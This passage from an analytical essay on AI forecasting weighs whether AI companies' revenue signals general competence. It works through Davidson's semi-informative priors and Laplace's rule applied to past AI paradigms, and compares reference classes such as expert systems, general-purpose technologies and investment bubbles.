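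Revenue could stop tracking the index for several reasons. The forecasters mention changes in the share of computing power that a company devotes to serving customers and in the profit it makes on each sale. If a company moved half its chips from research to serving customers, its revenue could rise with no improvement in its models. The forecasters also accept that the relationship between revenue and the index may not be exponential. Readers of the AI Futures Project's blog added that competition could hold revenue down however capable the models became. Another reader argued that trial projects and supplier-financed computing deals could push revenue up without any gain in capability. Trials are the more serious concern, because most of Anthropic's large customers are new.

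Events since the August forecast have somewhat weakened the evidence for a link between capability and revenue. Anthropic's third-quarter growth of 47 percent is equivalent to about 4.7-fold growth a year, just below the group's range. In September, OpenAI released Astra, which scored far higher than its predecessor on several benchmarks, but OpenAI's annualized revenue stayed flat through November. Customers may need time to adopt a better model, and a few months of data cannot refute a trend that has lasted several years. But if OpenAI's sales were still flat after a year of similar improvements, the assumed relationship would be wrong for at least one of the two main companies.

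The three methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters found mildly encouraging. This agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had made each estimate, but the same small group chose the parameters for all three and acknowledged that it might have been unconsciously biased towards its existing views.

Steady revenue may be weak evidence of how general today's models are, but it makes further progress more likely. In the group's model, each tenfold increase in training computation adds a fixed number of points to the index, and revenue helps to pay for that computation. A company selling expert systems in 1989 could spend its revenue on writing more rules, which improved the program on one subject, whereas a company selling language models can fund a larger training run, which may improve the model on hundreds of tasks.

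### Diffusion and "normal technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue that even very capable AI would change the economy slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing AI methods, building useful products, and diffusion, which is the spread of those products through companies and everyday life. Methods can improve in months, but diffusion depends on how fast people and institutions change. For example, a hospital has to train staff, find out how a system fails and decide who is responsible when it does. Adoption should be even slower where errors are dangerous.

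Their main historical comparison is electricity. Factories gained little from replacing a central steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after owners redesigned their buildings and production lines around many small motors. If AI follows this pattern, its effects will take decades, and higher benchmark scores will not speed them up much.

The growth of generative AI is partly a problem for this view. Nearly 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, less than four years after its release, so individuals have adopted it much faster than factories adopted electric motors. But Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably say that most of this use is the easy part of diffusion, because asking a chatbot for a recipe doesn't require anyone to redesign a factory. Higher revenue would be evidence against their view only if it came from companies that had reorganised their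 work around AI.

Those who expect rapid change reply that AI companies can be the first to use their own models. They don't need outside permission to let AI write their code or run their experiments, and their employees already know how to use it. If AI speeds up their research, the next model arrives sooner and speeds it up further. On this view, slow adoption elsewhere hardly matters at first, because the most important work happens within a few companies. The AI Futures Project includes this feedback loop in its forecasting model.

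The current strength of the feedback is uncertain. In an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff, engineers estimated that AI made them about four times as fast. Kokotajlo gives more weight to other evidence for his figure of two. He treats 1.04 as something like a lower bound, based on a METR study that found speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR believed its figures were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part and risk working without it.

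The forecasters' August model also allows for the time needed to train a new AI model before any software improvement takes effect, which makes a very sudden acceleration less likely. Brendan, another of the forecasters, suspected that nobody could speed up some other steps either, and he cut the forecasting model's 70 percent chance of reaching Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60 percent.

Even if AI automates its own development, people would still have to test new drugs on patients and build new factories. One reader of the group's blog predicted that models would soon saturate today's benchmarks while radiologists stayed well paid and plumbers still unclogged drains. The opposing view is that sufficiently capable AI would speed up testing and building too. Present revenue can't show which view is right, because both allow for several years of fast growth.

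Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, conclude that such disputes are mostly about how technology changes society, and only partly about AI. One influential school, associated with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, holds that each technology levels off but a better one takes over, so progress as a whole keeps accelerating. Someone who believes this could dismiss a fall in OpenAI's sales as one technology leveling off, while someone who believes that institutions set the pace of change could dismiss a rise as early enthusiasm. Revenue would be a fair test only if both said in advance what revenue they expected.

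### How far revenue should move a forecast

A forecaster can put a number on the evidence by comparing how likely the revenue would be in each case:

New odds = old odds × (chance of this revenue if current methods lead to general competence ÷ chance of this revenue if they don't)

Suppose someone starts with a 10 percent probability, or odds of 1 to 9, that current methods will lead to general competence within ten years. They think today's revenue had a 90 percent chance of occurring if this is true and a 60 percent chance if it is false, since useful coding and writing assistants could earn this much without ever becoming general. The ratio of these two chances is 1.5, so the odds become 1.5 to 9 and the probability rises to about 14 percent.

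The figures are invented, but the result is about the right size. To reach 50 percent from revenue alone, the forecaster would have to believe that today's sales are nine times as likely on the general path as on the narrow one. That is very hard to defend, because search advertising and Keytruda earn large revenues without general intelligence. The adjustment should be smaller still for anyone who has already accounted for benchmark scores, since better models contribute to both higher scores and higher sales.

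Revenue is more informative about transformation, as distinct from competence, when it is large compared with what people earn for the same work. If customers pay no more for AI than they would pay people, each dollar of revenue from replacing labour represents at least a dollar of labour replaced. American workers in GDPval's 44 occupations earn $3 trillion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic's expected 2026 revenue of $85 billion is less than 3 percent of that, and it is unrealistic to assume that all of it comes from replacing those workers.

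One commenter on LessWrong's discussion of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) suggested a nearer threshold, when AI coding revenue is about to overtake the combined income of all software engineers. The roughly 1.7 million software developers in the United States earn an average of about $140,000 each, or around $240 billion a year in total. AI coding revenue above that level would be hard to explain unless AI had greatly changed the profession, but software development is far from the whole economy.

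Annual AI revenue of $1 trillion from work that people used to do would be about a third of the pay in the 44 occupations, or 3 percent of US GDP. At around that scale, revenue would begin to measure economic transformation directly, because companies could not spend so much on AI without large changes in employment or output that would also appear in other statistics. The change would still be much smaller than an industrial revolution. The two companies' combined revenue would reach $1 trillion in about a year and a half if it kept growing almost fivefold a year, as it probably did in 2026, or in more than three and a half years if it doubled each year.

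Low revenue is much less informative, because AI may be cheap. The next table shows how much of the $3 trillion of work a given revenue could represent at different prices.

| Annual revenue from replacing labour | AI costs the same as people | AI costs a tenth as much |
|---|---|---|
| $85 billion | 3% | 28% |
| $300 billion | 10% | 100% |
| $1 trillion | 33% | More than all of it |

If competition cut prices to a tenth of human wages, AI could do all the work in these occupations for $300 billion a year, only about 50 percent more than Google's search advertising revenue in 2024. AI could also transform science before its effects appeared in sales. If AI automated the work behind scientific and technological progress, as Karnofsky described, a company might use its best models mainly for its own research. It would record the cost of running them but no revenue until it had something to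 sell.

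## Which measure of success a reference class should use

A forecaster should score past cases on the outcome being forecast. Someone estimating the chance that generative AI will reach general competence should ask how many earlier attempts reached it, while someone estimating the chance that today's AI companies will survive should ask how many earlier ones did. Citing the closure of expert systems vendors as evidence that AI will never match people breaks this rule, as does citing XCON's savings as evidence that it will.

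No AI paradigm is yet widely agreed to have reached general competence, so every past paradigm counts as a failure by that measure. A forecaster then has to decide how much weight to give those failures. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, developed a method for this in 2021.

### Davidson's framework

In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Davidson imagined a person who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and heard each year only how much effort had gone into AI and that nobody had built AGI. He asked what that person should believe in 2021. He defined AGI as one or more programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than a human would cost.

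He began with a formula that the mathematician Laplace devised for estimating whether the sun will rise tomorrow:

Chance of success on the next trial = (successes + 1) ÷ (trials + 2)

The extra numbers work as if the forecaster had already seen one success and one failure. If each year since 1956 is a trial, there had been 64 failures by 2020, so the chance of AGI was 1 in 66 for the next year and 20 percent by 2036. But the same rule gives the researchers of 1956 a 50 percent chance of succeeding in their first year and a 91 percent chance within ten years, though ambitious research projects almost never succeed that fast.

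Davidson kept the structure and let the forecaster choose four inputs:

- **First-trial probability (p).** This is the chance of success on the first trial, before any failures.
- **Virtual successes (v).** This number sets how firmly the forecaster holds that starting estimate. The higher it is, the less each failure lowers the estimate.
- **Start time.** Failures before this date do not count.
- **Trial definition.** A trial can be a year, or a fixed increase in research effort or computing power.

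After n failures, the estimate is:

Chance of success on the next trial = v ÷ (v/p + n)

Laplace's rule is the case where p is 1/2 and v, the number of virtual successes, is 1. If p is 1/100 and v is 1, the chance of success after 100 failures is 1 ÷ (100 + 100), or 1 in 200. If v were 10, the chance would fall only to 1 in 110, and if v were 0.1, it would fall to 1 in 1,100. Davidson found the drop to 1 in 1,100 far too large and preferred values of v between 0.5 and 1.

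The first-trial probability matters most. The table assumes yearly trials, a 1956 start and one virtual success. The last column, calculated from the same assumptions, gives the chance that AI research would have gone 64 years without producing AGI.

| First-trial probability | Chance of AGI by 2036 | Chance of 64 failures in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 20% | 1.5% |
| 1/50 | 12% | 43% |
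| 1/100 | 8.9% | 61% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 82% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.5% | 94% |

The failure to build AGI so far is strong evidence only against Laplace's starting point. A forecaster who thought in 1956 that each year had a 1 in 300 chance should not have been surprised by 64 years without AGI.

Davidson settled on about 1/300 after looking at four reference classes, none of which consists of AI paradigms. He gave most weight to the first, ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. He listed 11 that succeeded, which took a median of 75 years, and lowered his estimate because the list leaves out failures. The second class, developments that transformed work and society, suggested a figure below 1/130, assuming there have been two. The third, technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020, suggested a figure below 1/100, since a higher one would predict an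 implausible number of breakthroughs per decade. The fourth, well-known mathematical conjectures, had the best data but was the least relevant, and its members had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in a given year. Davidson called all four arguments fairly weak and thought a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a useful guide to the method, mistakenly gives his first-trial probability as 4 percent, which is the resulting chance of AGI by 2036. A first-trial probability of 4 percent would give about a 15 percent chance by that year.

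Davidson also defined a trial in two other ways, as a 1 percent increase in the total years of work by AI researchers and as a 1 percent increase in the computation used to develop the largest AI system. His central estimates of the probability of AGI by 2036 were 4 percent with calendar years, 8 percent with researcher-years and 15 percent with computation. The last two are higher partly because these inputs were growing quickly. If the computation used for the largest system doubles in a year, that year contains about 70 trials. He gave each version a weight of 30 percent, kept 10 percent for the possibility that AGI is impossible, and arrived at about 8 percent by 2036, with a plausible range of 1 to 18 percent. According to Karnofsky, the central estimates were 13 percent by 2060 and 20 percent by 2100.

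In the computation version, commercial success affects the number of trials because revenue helps pay for larger training runs, but it doesn't affect how the trials are scored. Davidson assumed that spending on computation would rise to $1 billion by 2036. OpenAI spent $19.2 billion on research and development in 2025, so a single run will probably cost $1 billion well before 2036. His assumption therefore looks too low.

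The method leaves out evidence of how close AI is to AGI. In 2021 Davidson thought this made his short-term estimates too high, since the best systems were nowhere near AGI. Today the same omission may make them too low. Someone who updated the calendar-year version at the end of 2026 would count six more years of failure and have ten years left instead of sixteen, so the chance by 2036 would fall from 4.2 to 2.6 percent. The calculation gives the year of GPT-6 Astra the same weight as a year in the 1970s. It therefore provides a starting estimate, which the forecaster should adjust for benchmark results and other direct evidence.

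### Past paradigms as trials

People who dismiss AI forecasts usually count paradigms instead of years. Suppose there were four before deep learning:

- Problem-solving search, programs from the 1950s and 1960s that tried sequences of steps until one reached a goal
- Perceptrons, simple neural networks from the same period
- Expert systems
- The neural networks of the 1980s, which had more layers and better training methods

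None of the four past paradigms reached general competence. If generative AI is the fifth trial, Laplace's rule gives it a chance of doing so of 1 ÷ (4 + 2), or 1 in 6.

If expert systems are left out because most of their developers were not aiming at general intelligence, three failures remain and the chance rises by only about three percentage points, to 1 in 5.

The starting estimate is worth much more, as the next table shows.

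| First-trial probability | All four paradigms | Without expert systems |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 in 6 (17%) | 1 in 5 (20%) |
| 1/10 | 1 in 14 (7.1%) | 1 in 13 (7.7%) |
| 1/100 | 1 in 104 (1.0%) | 1 in 103 (1.0%) |

A first-trial probability of 1/2 assumes the earliest search programs had an even chance of leading to general competence. That is hard to defend, so 1/10 is probably the better choice. With that figure, how expert systems are treated changes the result by about half a percentage point. The effect is even smaller in Davidson's calendar-year version, where removing ten years of trials for the 1980s raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2 to 4.3 percent.

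Scoring the same paradigms by commercial success gives a different result. If expert systems count as the one success among the four, Laplace's rule gives (1 + 1) ÷ (4 + 2), or 1 in 3. This is the chance that the fifth paradigm will make money, not the chance that it will be generally competent. With a first-trial probability of 1/10, this estimate drops to 1 in 7.

Even the count of one success is doubtful. XCON passed the user's test, but the typical tool vendor would fail the seller's test. By that test there are arguably no successes in four, which brings the answer back to 1 in 6. The AI market that the US Commerce Department described in 1994 also included neural networks, and if they count as a second success, the answer is 1 in 2. A forecaster can therefore move the answer from 1 in 6 to 1 in 2 by changing only the definition of commercial success, while keeping the same four paradigms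 and the same starting estimate.

### Failed bids for general intelligence

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has argued for comparing the present with earlier waves of excitement about AI. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he listed booms in the 1930s, the 1960s and 1970s, and the 1990s, and said that each time people pointed to impressive demonstrations as their main evidence. Researchers in the 1960s thought that a program able to play chess could do anything, and he thought people amazed by AlphaGo were repeating that mistake. He expected human-level AI to take at least a century, and perhaps several.

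Hanson's comparison follows the matching rule, because he was forecasting human-level AI and judged past booms by whether their demonstrations led to it. His list doesn't mention the 1980s, when businesses bought expert systems, so his argument doesn't depend on counting those systems as a failed attempt.

He also gave a reason to think the odds for the next few years are lower than a constant yearly chance would suggest. If AI is expected to take 200 years and has the same chance of arriving each year, the chance for next year is 1 in 200. But if researchers can tell after several decades that they are only halfway, the chance of finishing within five years is much smaller. He believed experienced researchers could tell how far along they were, and that they agreed AI was not close.

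In 2019 Hanson gave the right test for his own view, which is whether the current evidence differs in degree from the evidence that impressed people in earlier booms. AlphaGo could be seen as more of the same, since it played only board games. Today's models are harder to fit into that pattern because a single model writes software, drafts legal documents and works out the rules of unfamiliar games, which no earlier demonstration did. This does not prove that general competence is near, but it makes the record of failed attempts a weaker guide than it was when Hanson cited it. He also suggested tracking the automation of American jobs as a sign of progress, which would be a good measure for forecasting transformation.

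### Commercial AI booms

Hanson has also made commercial predictions. *This AI boom will also bust* compares AI to an innovation in pipes. An improvement that made every pipe cheaper could be worth as much as everything people now spend on pipes, or more, and most of the gains would come from small pipes if most pipe use is small. The same would not hold for an improvement to only the very largest pipes. The comparison is about how much of the economy an innovation can improve, which is a separate question from how intelligent it is.

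Robin Hanson also bet that OpenAI's GPT line of language models would bring in less than $1 billion from customers before 2025. Metaculus' *Will Robin Hanson win a bet* (2020) resolved No, and OpenAI's revenue was $3.7 billion in 2024 alone. A forecaster who had judged past AI booms by sellers' revenue would have shared his doubts, because the expert systems vendors never approached $1 billion in a year, even after adjusting for inflation. That forecaster would have been wrong despite using revenue to measure both the past booms and the outcome of the bet.

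The lost bet is weak evidence about Hanson's forecast of a century or more to human-level AI, because high revenue is only modest evidence of general intelligence. It does show that a commercial reference class of earlier AI booms can badly mispredict commercial success. Such a class has only one or two members, and a forecaster who uses it assumes that a few decades of small markets limit the size of the next one.

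### General-purpose technologies

Wang and Chen ask whether the market is in a bubble or is valuing a durable general-purpose technology like electricity, which many industries use and build on. Narayanan and Kapoor also use general-purpose technologies as a reference class when they compare AI with the slow electrification of factories.

The class of general-purpose technologies is a good guide to how fast a technology spreads but a poor guide to whether it will spread at all. Historians apply the term "general-purpose" to technologies that succeeded, so the class contains almost no failures. A fair test would need every technology that people once expected to be general-purpose, including the ones that disappointed, and there is no agreed list of these.

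Investors built canals in the first half of the nineteenth century, and railroads then made them redundant. EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) suggests that the same could happen to large language models. This would be a partial failure. AI would still be a general-purpose technology, but the companies and investors behind today's version could lose money. The forecaster has to decide whether to forecast the success of AI as a whole or of one way of building it.

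### Generative AI as a class of its own

Some people think no earlier AI paradigm is comparable to the current one, because none sold on its scale. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* describes growth above 100 percent a year at several billion dollars of revenue as "bordering on unprecedented". It cites data from the investment firm ICONIQ showing that, among fast-growing software companies with revenues above $50 million, growth rates tend to fall by a third to a half each time revenue doubles. OpenAI and Anthropic have grown much faster than that pattern predicts.

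If generative AI is the only member of its reference class, the class contains no past trials. Setting n to zero in Davidson's formula leaves only p, so the forecast equals the forecaster's initial estimate. Treating generative AI as unique may be justified, but it removes the historical evidence without replacing it.

The software companies are still a useful class for forecasting revenue. OpenAI expects its revenue to grow 168 percent in 2026, from $13 billion to $35 billion. If its growth then slowed as it did at ICONIQ's companies, revenue in 2027 would be between $57 billion and $68 billion. OpenAI has told investors that it could reach $105 billion. It has beaten the usual pattern before, so the lower range is not a firm forecast, but an investor should want a specific reason to believe the higher figure.

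### Small samples and repeated failure

Four paradigms can support only a weak conclusion. Under Laplace's assumptions, four failures give a 95 percent probability that the true success rate is below 45 percent, a range that runs from nearly impossible to nearly even odds. The estimate of 1 in 6 is the average of the possible rates, weighted by their probability.

A short record also can't justify near-certainty that generative AI will fail. From the same starting point, it would take 98 failures to bring the chance of success down to 1 in 100. Anyone more confident than that must be relying on a low first-trial probability or on a specific argument, such as LeCun's case that language models lack something essential. Similarly, in Davidson's framework, a chance of AGI by 2036 below about 5 percent would have to come mainly from a belief, formed before AI research began, that AGI would probably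 take hundreds or thousands of years.

A record of attempts contains no successes until the first one. In 1902, a list of attempts at powered aeroplane flight would have contained only failures. This is a good reason to use a formula like Davidson's, which never falls to zero, instead of the simple base rate. It also means that the record would look the same whether general competence was two years or two hundred years away.

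### Freedom to choose the class

A forecaster who wants a particular answer can usually find a reference class that gives it. Karnofsky claims that this may be the most important century. One reply is that humanity has had between 500 and 50,000 centuries and might have as many again, so the starting probability that any one of them is the most important is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. He answers that this century is unusual because the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history.

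Forecasts of economic growth also depend on the choice of reference class, even when they use real data on the same quantity. Over the past 200 years the world economy has grown by a few percent a year, which makes an AI-driven jump to 30 percent look very unlikely. Over thousands of years growth has accelerated, and one projection of that longer trend, which Karnofsky cites, implies explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. He does not treat the projection as his main forecast, but it weakens the objection that the world never changes that fast.

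Davidson's reviewers proposed other reference classes, such as hard business problems and ancient ambitions like immortality, teleportation and turning lead into gold cheaply. A class of ancient ambitions would give a much lower probability of AGI. Davidson's start-time tests show a similar effect. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, moving the start from 1956 to 5000 BC cuts the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2 to 0.22 percent. But technology developed far more slowly in ancient times, and when Davidson weighted each year by technological progress, the chance rose back to about 3 percent.

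The usual remedy is to choose the class and the scoring rule before calculating anything. Nobody can do this properly for expert systems, because everyone already knows how they ended. A forecaster can still publish the results for several classes, including ones that contradict the forecast, and explain how they are weighted. Davidson did both, and checked whether his method would make absurd predictions about other technologies. This does not remove the need for judgement, but readers can see where it entered and substitute their own.

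### Paradigms that depend on one another

Laplace's rule assumes that every trial has the same unknown chance of success, and that we learn nothing from a failure except that it failed. But AI paradigms build on one another. Generative AI descends from the neural networks of the 1980s, which descended from perceptrons. If these count as one attempt that is still under way, the only finished failures are problem-solving search and expert systems. The rule then gives generative AI a 1 in 4 chance of success, or 1 in 3 if expert systems are also left out. Splitting expert systems into medical and industrial ones would instead lower the estimate.

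Davidson solves this by fixing the chance of success over a whole period and then working out p. Suppose a forecaster thinks that four paradigms had an even chance of including a success. With one virtual success, that makes p equal to 1/5, and after four failures the fifth paradigm has a 1 in 9 chance. If a critic splits every paradigm in two, the same belief makes p equal to 1/9, with each half counted as a paradigm. After eight failures, the next two halves together again have a 1 in 9 chance, so cutting history into smaller pieces no longer changes the result.

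This does not solve the problem of progress between trials. Researchers in the 1980s had far less computing power and data than researchers have now, so their failures are weaker evidence about today's chances than the formula assumes. Davidson also tested models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. In these models, the yearly chance of success starts very low, rises to a peak and then slowly falls. After a few decades, their yearly chances were within a factor of two of his simpler model's, because neither approach assumes any knowledge of how many steps remain. He tested only a few such models. A forecaster who has evidence about the remaining steps should use it and rely less on the count of failures.

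### The argument over the "outside view"

Forecasters often call using past cases the "outside view" and contrast it with an "inside view" based on the details of the case. The phrase gained prestige from research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose forecasting tournaments suggested that it helps to start from how often similar things have happened. In *Taboo “Outside View”*, Kokotajlo (2021) argued that people should stop using both phrases.

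His main complaint was that people now use "outside view" for very different methods, including calculating a frequency from similar cases, extending a trend, averaging several models, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias, and feeling that a claim sounds too strange. He guessed that only about 20 percent of uses involve a reference class. Because the methods share a name, evidence for reference classes makes the others seem better supported than they are. He also objected to the idea that people must use the outside view for AGI because nobody has seen it happen. He thought this was backwards, because the outside view would help far more if there were past cases.

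Kokotajlo said he loved reference classes, but he wanted forecasters to name their method so that others could ask why it suited the question. He also distinguished a reference class from an analogy, which has a smaller sample and weaker similarities. By that standard, the comparison between expert systems and generative AI is an analogy, and so is the list of four paradigms. Davidson's set of mathematical conjectures has better data behind it, but its resemblance to AGI is weak. The AI Futures Project, in work Kokotajlo helped produce, extrapolates a trend in revenue.

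In a later review on the LessWrong copy of *Taboo “Outside View”*, a reader agreed that people should be more specific but called the ban too strong. The reviewer had learned to make better predictions by remembering to take what they called the outside view. They argued that concepts like "truth" and "capitalism" remain useful even though people often misuse the words, and that the point of avoiding a word is to work out what one means by it before using it again. They also said the slogan had usually made conversations worse. Kokotajlo found the milder version sensible but stood by his own. He said the deciding question was how the advice worked in practice, and other people had told him it helped. Another reader kept both phrases, using "outside" for reasoning from patterns and "inside" for reasoning from mechanisms.

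The critics are probably right that the distinction is useful, because counting failed paradigms and explaining why language models might lack common sense are different kinds of reasoning. But Kokotajlo's advice is especially valuable for arguments about the 1980s. "On the outside view, AI booms fail" sounds like a statistic. If the same claim is worded as "Two earlier AI booms ended in busts, and this one resembles them in some ways," a listener can immediately ask how similar the booms are and what counts as failure.

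### What each measure can forecast

The table matches each outcome with a suitable measure and shows how expert systems score on it.

| Outcome to forecast | Suitable measure | Record of expert systems |
|---|---|---|
| General competence | Performance on varied and unfamiliar tasks | Mostly not an attempt; Cyc tried and failed |
| Survival of AI sellers | Five years of revenue without relying on new investment | Mostly failures |
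| Lasting benefit to customers | Net savings and years in use | Mixed; a third of Gill's early systems continued to thrive |
| Transformative AI | Economic growth, scientific progress and the share of work AI does | No comparable effect |
| Investment crash | Share prices, defaults and cuts in capital spending | A small bust |

Neither general competence nor sales is enough to make AI transformative, but both are useful to measure because AI must be able to do the work and people must then use it widely. No past AI paradigm achieved general competence or became transformative, so a forecaster learns more from other technologies and from current tests than from the AI of the 1980s.

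An investment crash needs its own measure because a technology can succeed while its investors lose money. American railroad companies borrowed heavily in the nineteenth century until they had more bonds to sell than investors wanted. According to EconoFact, many went bankrupt, one of New York's biggest banks failed with them, and the panic of 1873 followed. The railroads still became essential, so a forecaster who judged them by their eventual usefulness would count a success and miss the crash. DeLong (2025) quotes the venture capitalist William Janeway making the same point about "productive bubbles", in which speculative money paid for new infrastructure and the companies that built it went bust.

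EconoFact describes three ways the AI boom could end badly. The technology could help some sectors but do little for overall productivity for years. It could work well, but competition could keep sellers from recovering their investment and leave customers with most of the gain. Or the boom could continue, with a few companies winning while others disappear, as Netscape and MySpace did. In the second case, the seller's and user's tests come closest to giving opposite results, as they did for the tool vendors and XCON. EconoFact advises watching whether adoption keeps growing, whether business customers become more productive, and whether people are buying shares mainly because prices have been rising.

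The expert systems bust is a poor guide to how much damage an AI crash could do today. Relative to the US economy, the AI-related capital spending expected in 2026 is about a hundred times the estimated AI investment of 1985. Railroads and the internet are better comparisons because both drew so much investment that its collapse affected the wider economy.

Some writers combine the two measures. Storm's *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on ‘Scaling’ AI* (2025) argues that adding more data, chips and money to language models must fail to produce AGI, and that the data-centre bubble will therefore pop. It cites a planned $5 trillion of data-centre investment between 2026 and 2030. The Takshashila Institution's *The AI Investment Cycle* (2026) treats whether AI works as a technology and whether today's investments pay off as separate questions. It argues that each large company invests heavily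 because falling behind could destroy it, whereas overspending would only cost money. When they all do this, total investment can be too high even if the technology works.

The link between the two can be written as a sum:

Chance of a crash = (chance AI becomes general × chance of a crash if it does) + (chance it doesn't × chance of a crash if it doesn't)

Suppose a crash has a 30 percent chance if AI becomes general and a 50 percent chance if it doesn't. If AI has a 1 in 6 chance of becoming general, the chance of a crash is about 47 percent. Tripling the chance of general AI to 1 in 2 lowers the chance of a crash only to 40 percent. These invented figures show why progress towards AGI should change a crash forecast only modestly, unless the forecaster thinks, as Storm does, that a crash is almost certain if AI doesn't become general. That is a strong assumption, because OpenAI and Anthropic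 already have large sales without AGI.

Share prices and sales can also move in opposite directions. *One AI bubble has already burst* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported an economist's conclusion that the bubble in AI shares was over by March 2026, even though Nvidia's quarterly revenue had just risen 73 percent in a year. The economist warned that another bubble was still growing and that soaring AI earnings might not last. Investors still wanted AI shares that November, however, when Anthropic's share offering set a record.

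Two people who disagreed about the risk had to choose between these measures when they bet on it. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* sets odds of $5,000 to $25,000 on a crash by the end of 2026, which implies a probability of 1 in 6. This happens to equal Laplace's estimate of the chance that generative AI will become generally competent, but the two figures have nothing else in common. The bettors defined a crash as at least two of the following:

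- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion.
- Anthropic's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $400 million.
- Nvidia's data-centre revenue falls below $8.5 billion in any quarter up to the end of 2026.

The two AI companies have already earned far more than those amounts in both years, so the bettor who predicted a crash can no longer win, even if AI shares lose most of their value before the end of December. A bet on the kind of crash that ruined railroad investors would have needed terms based on share prices, loan defaults or cancelled data centres.
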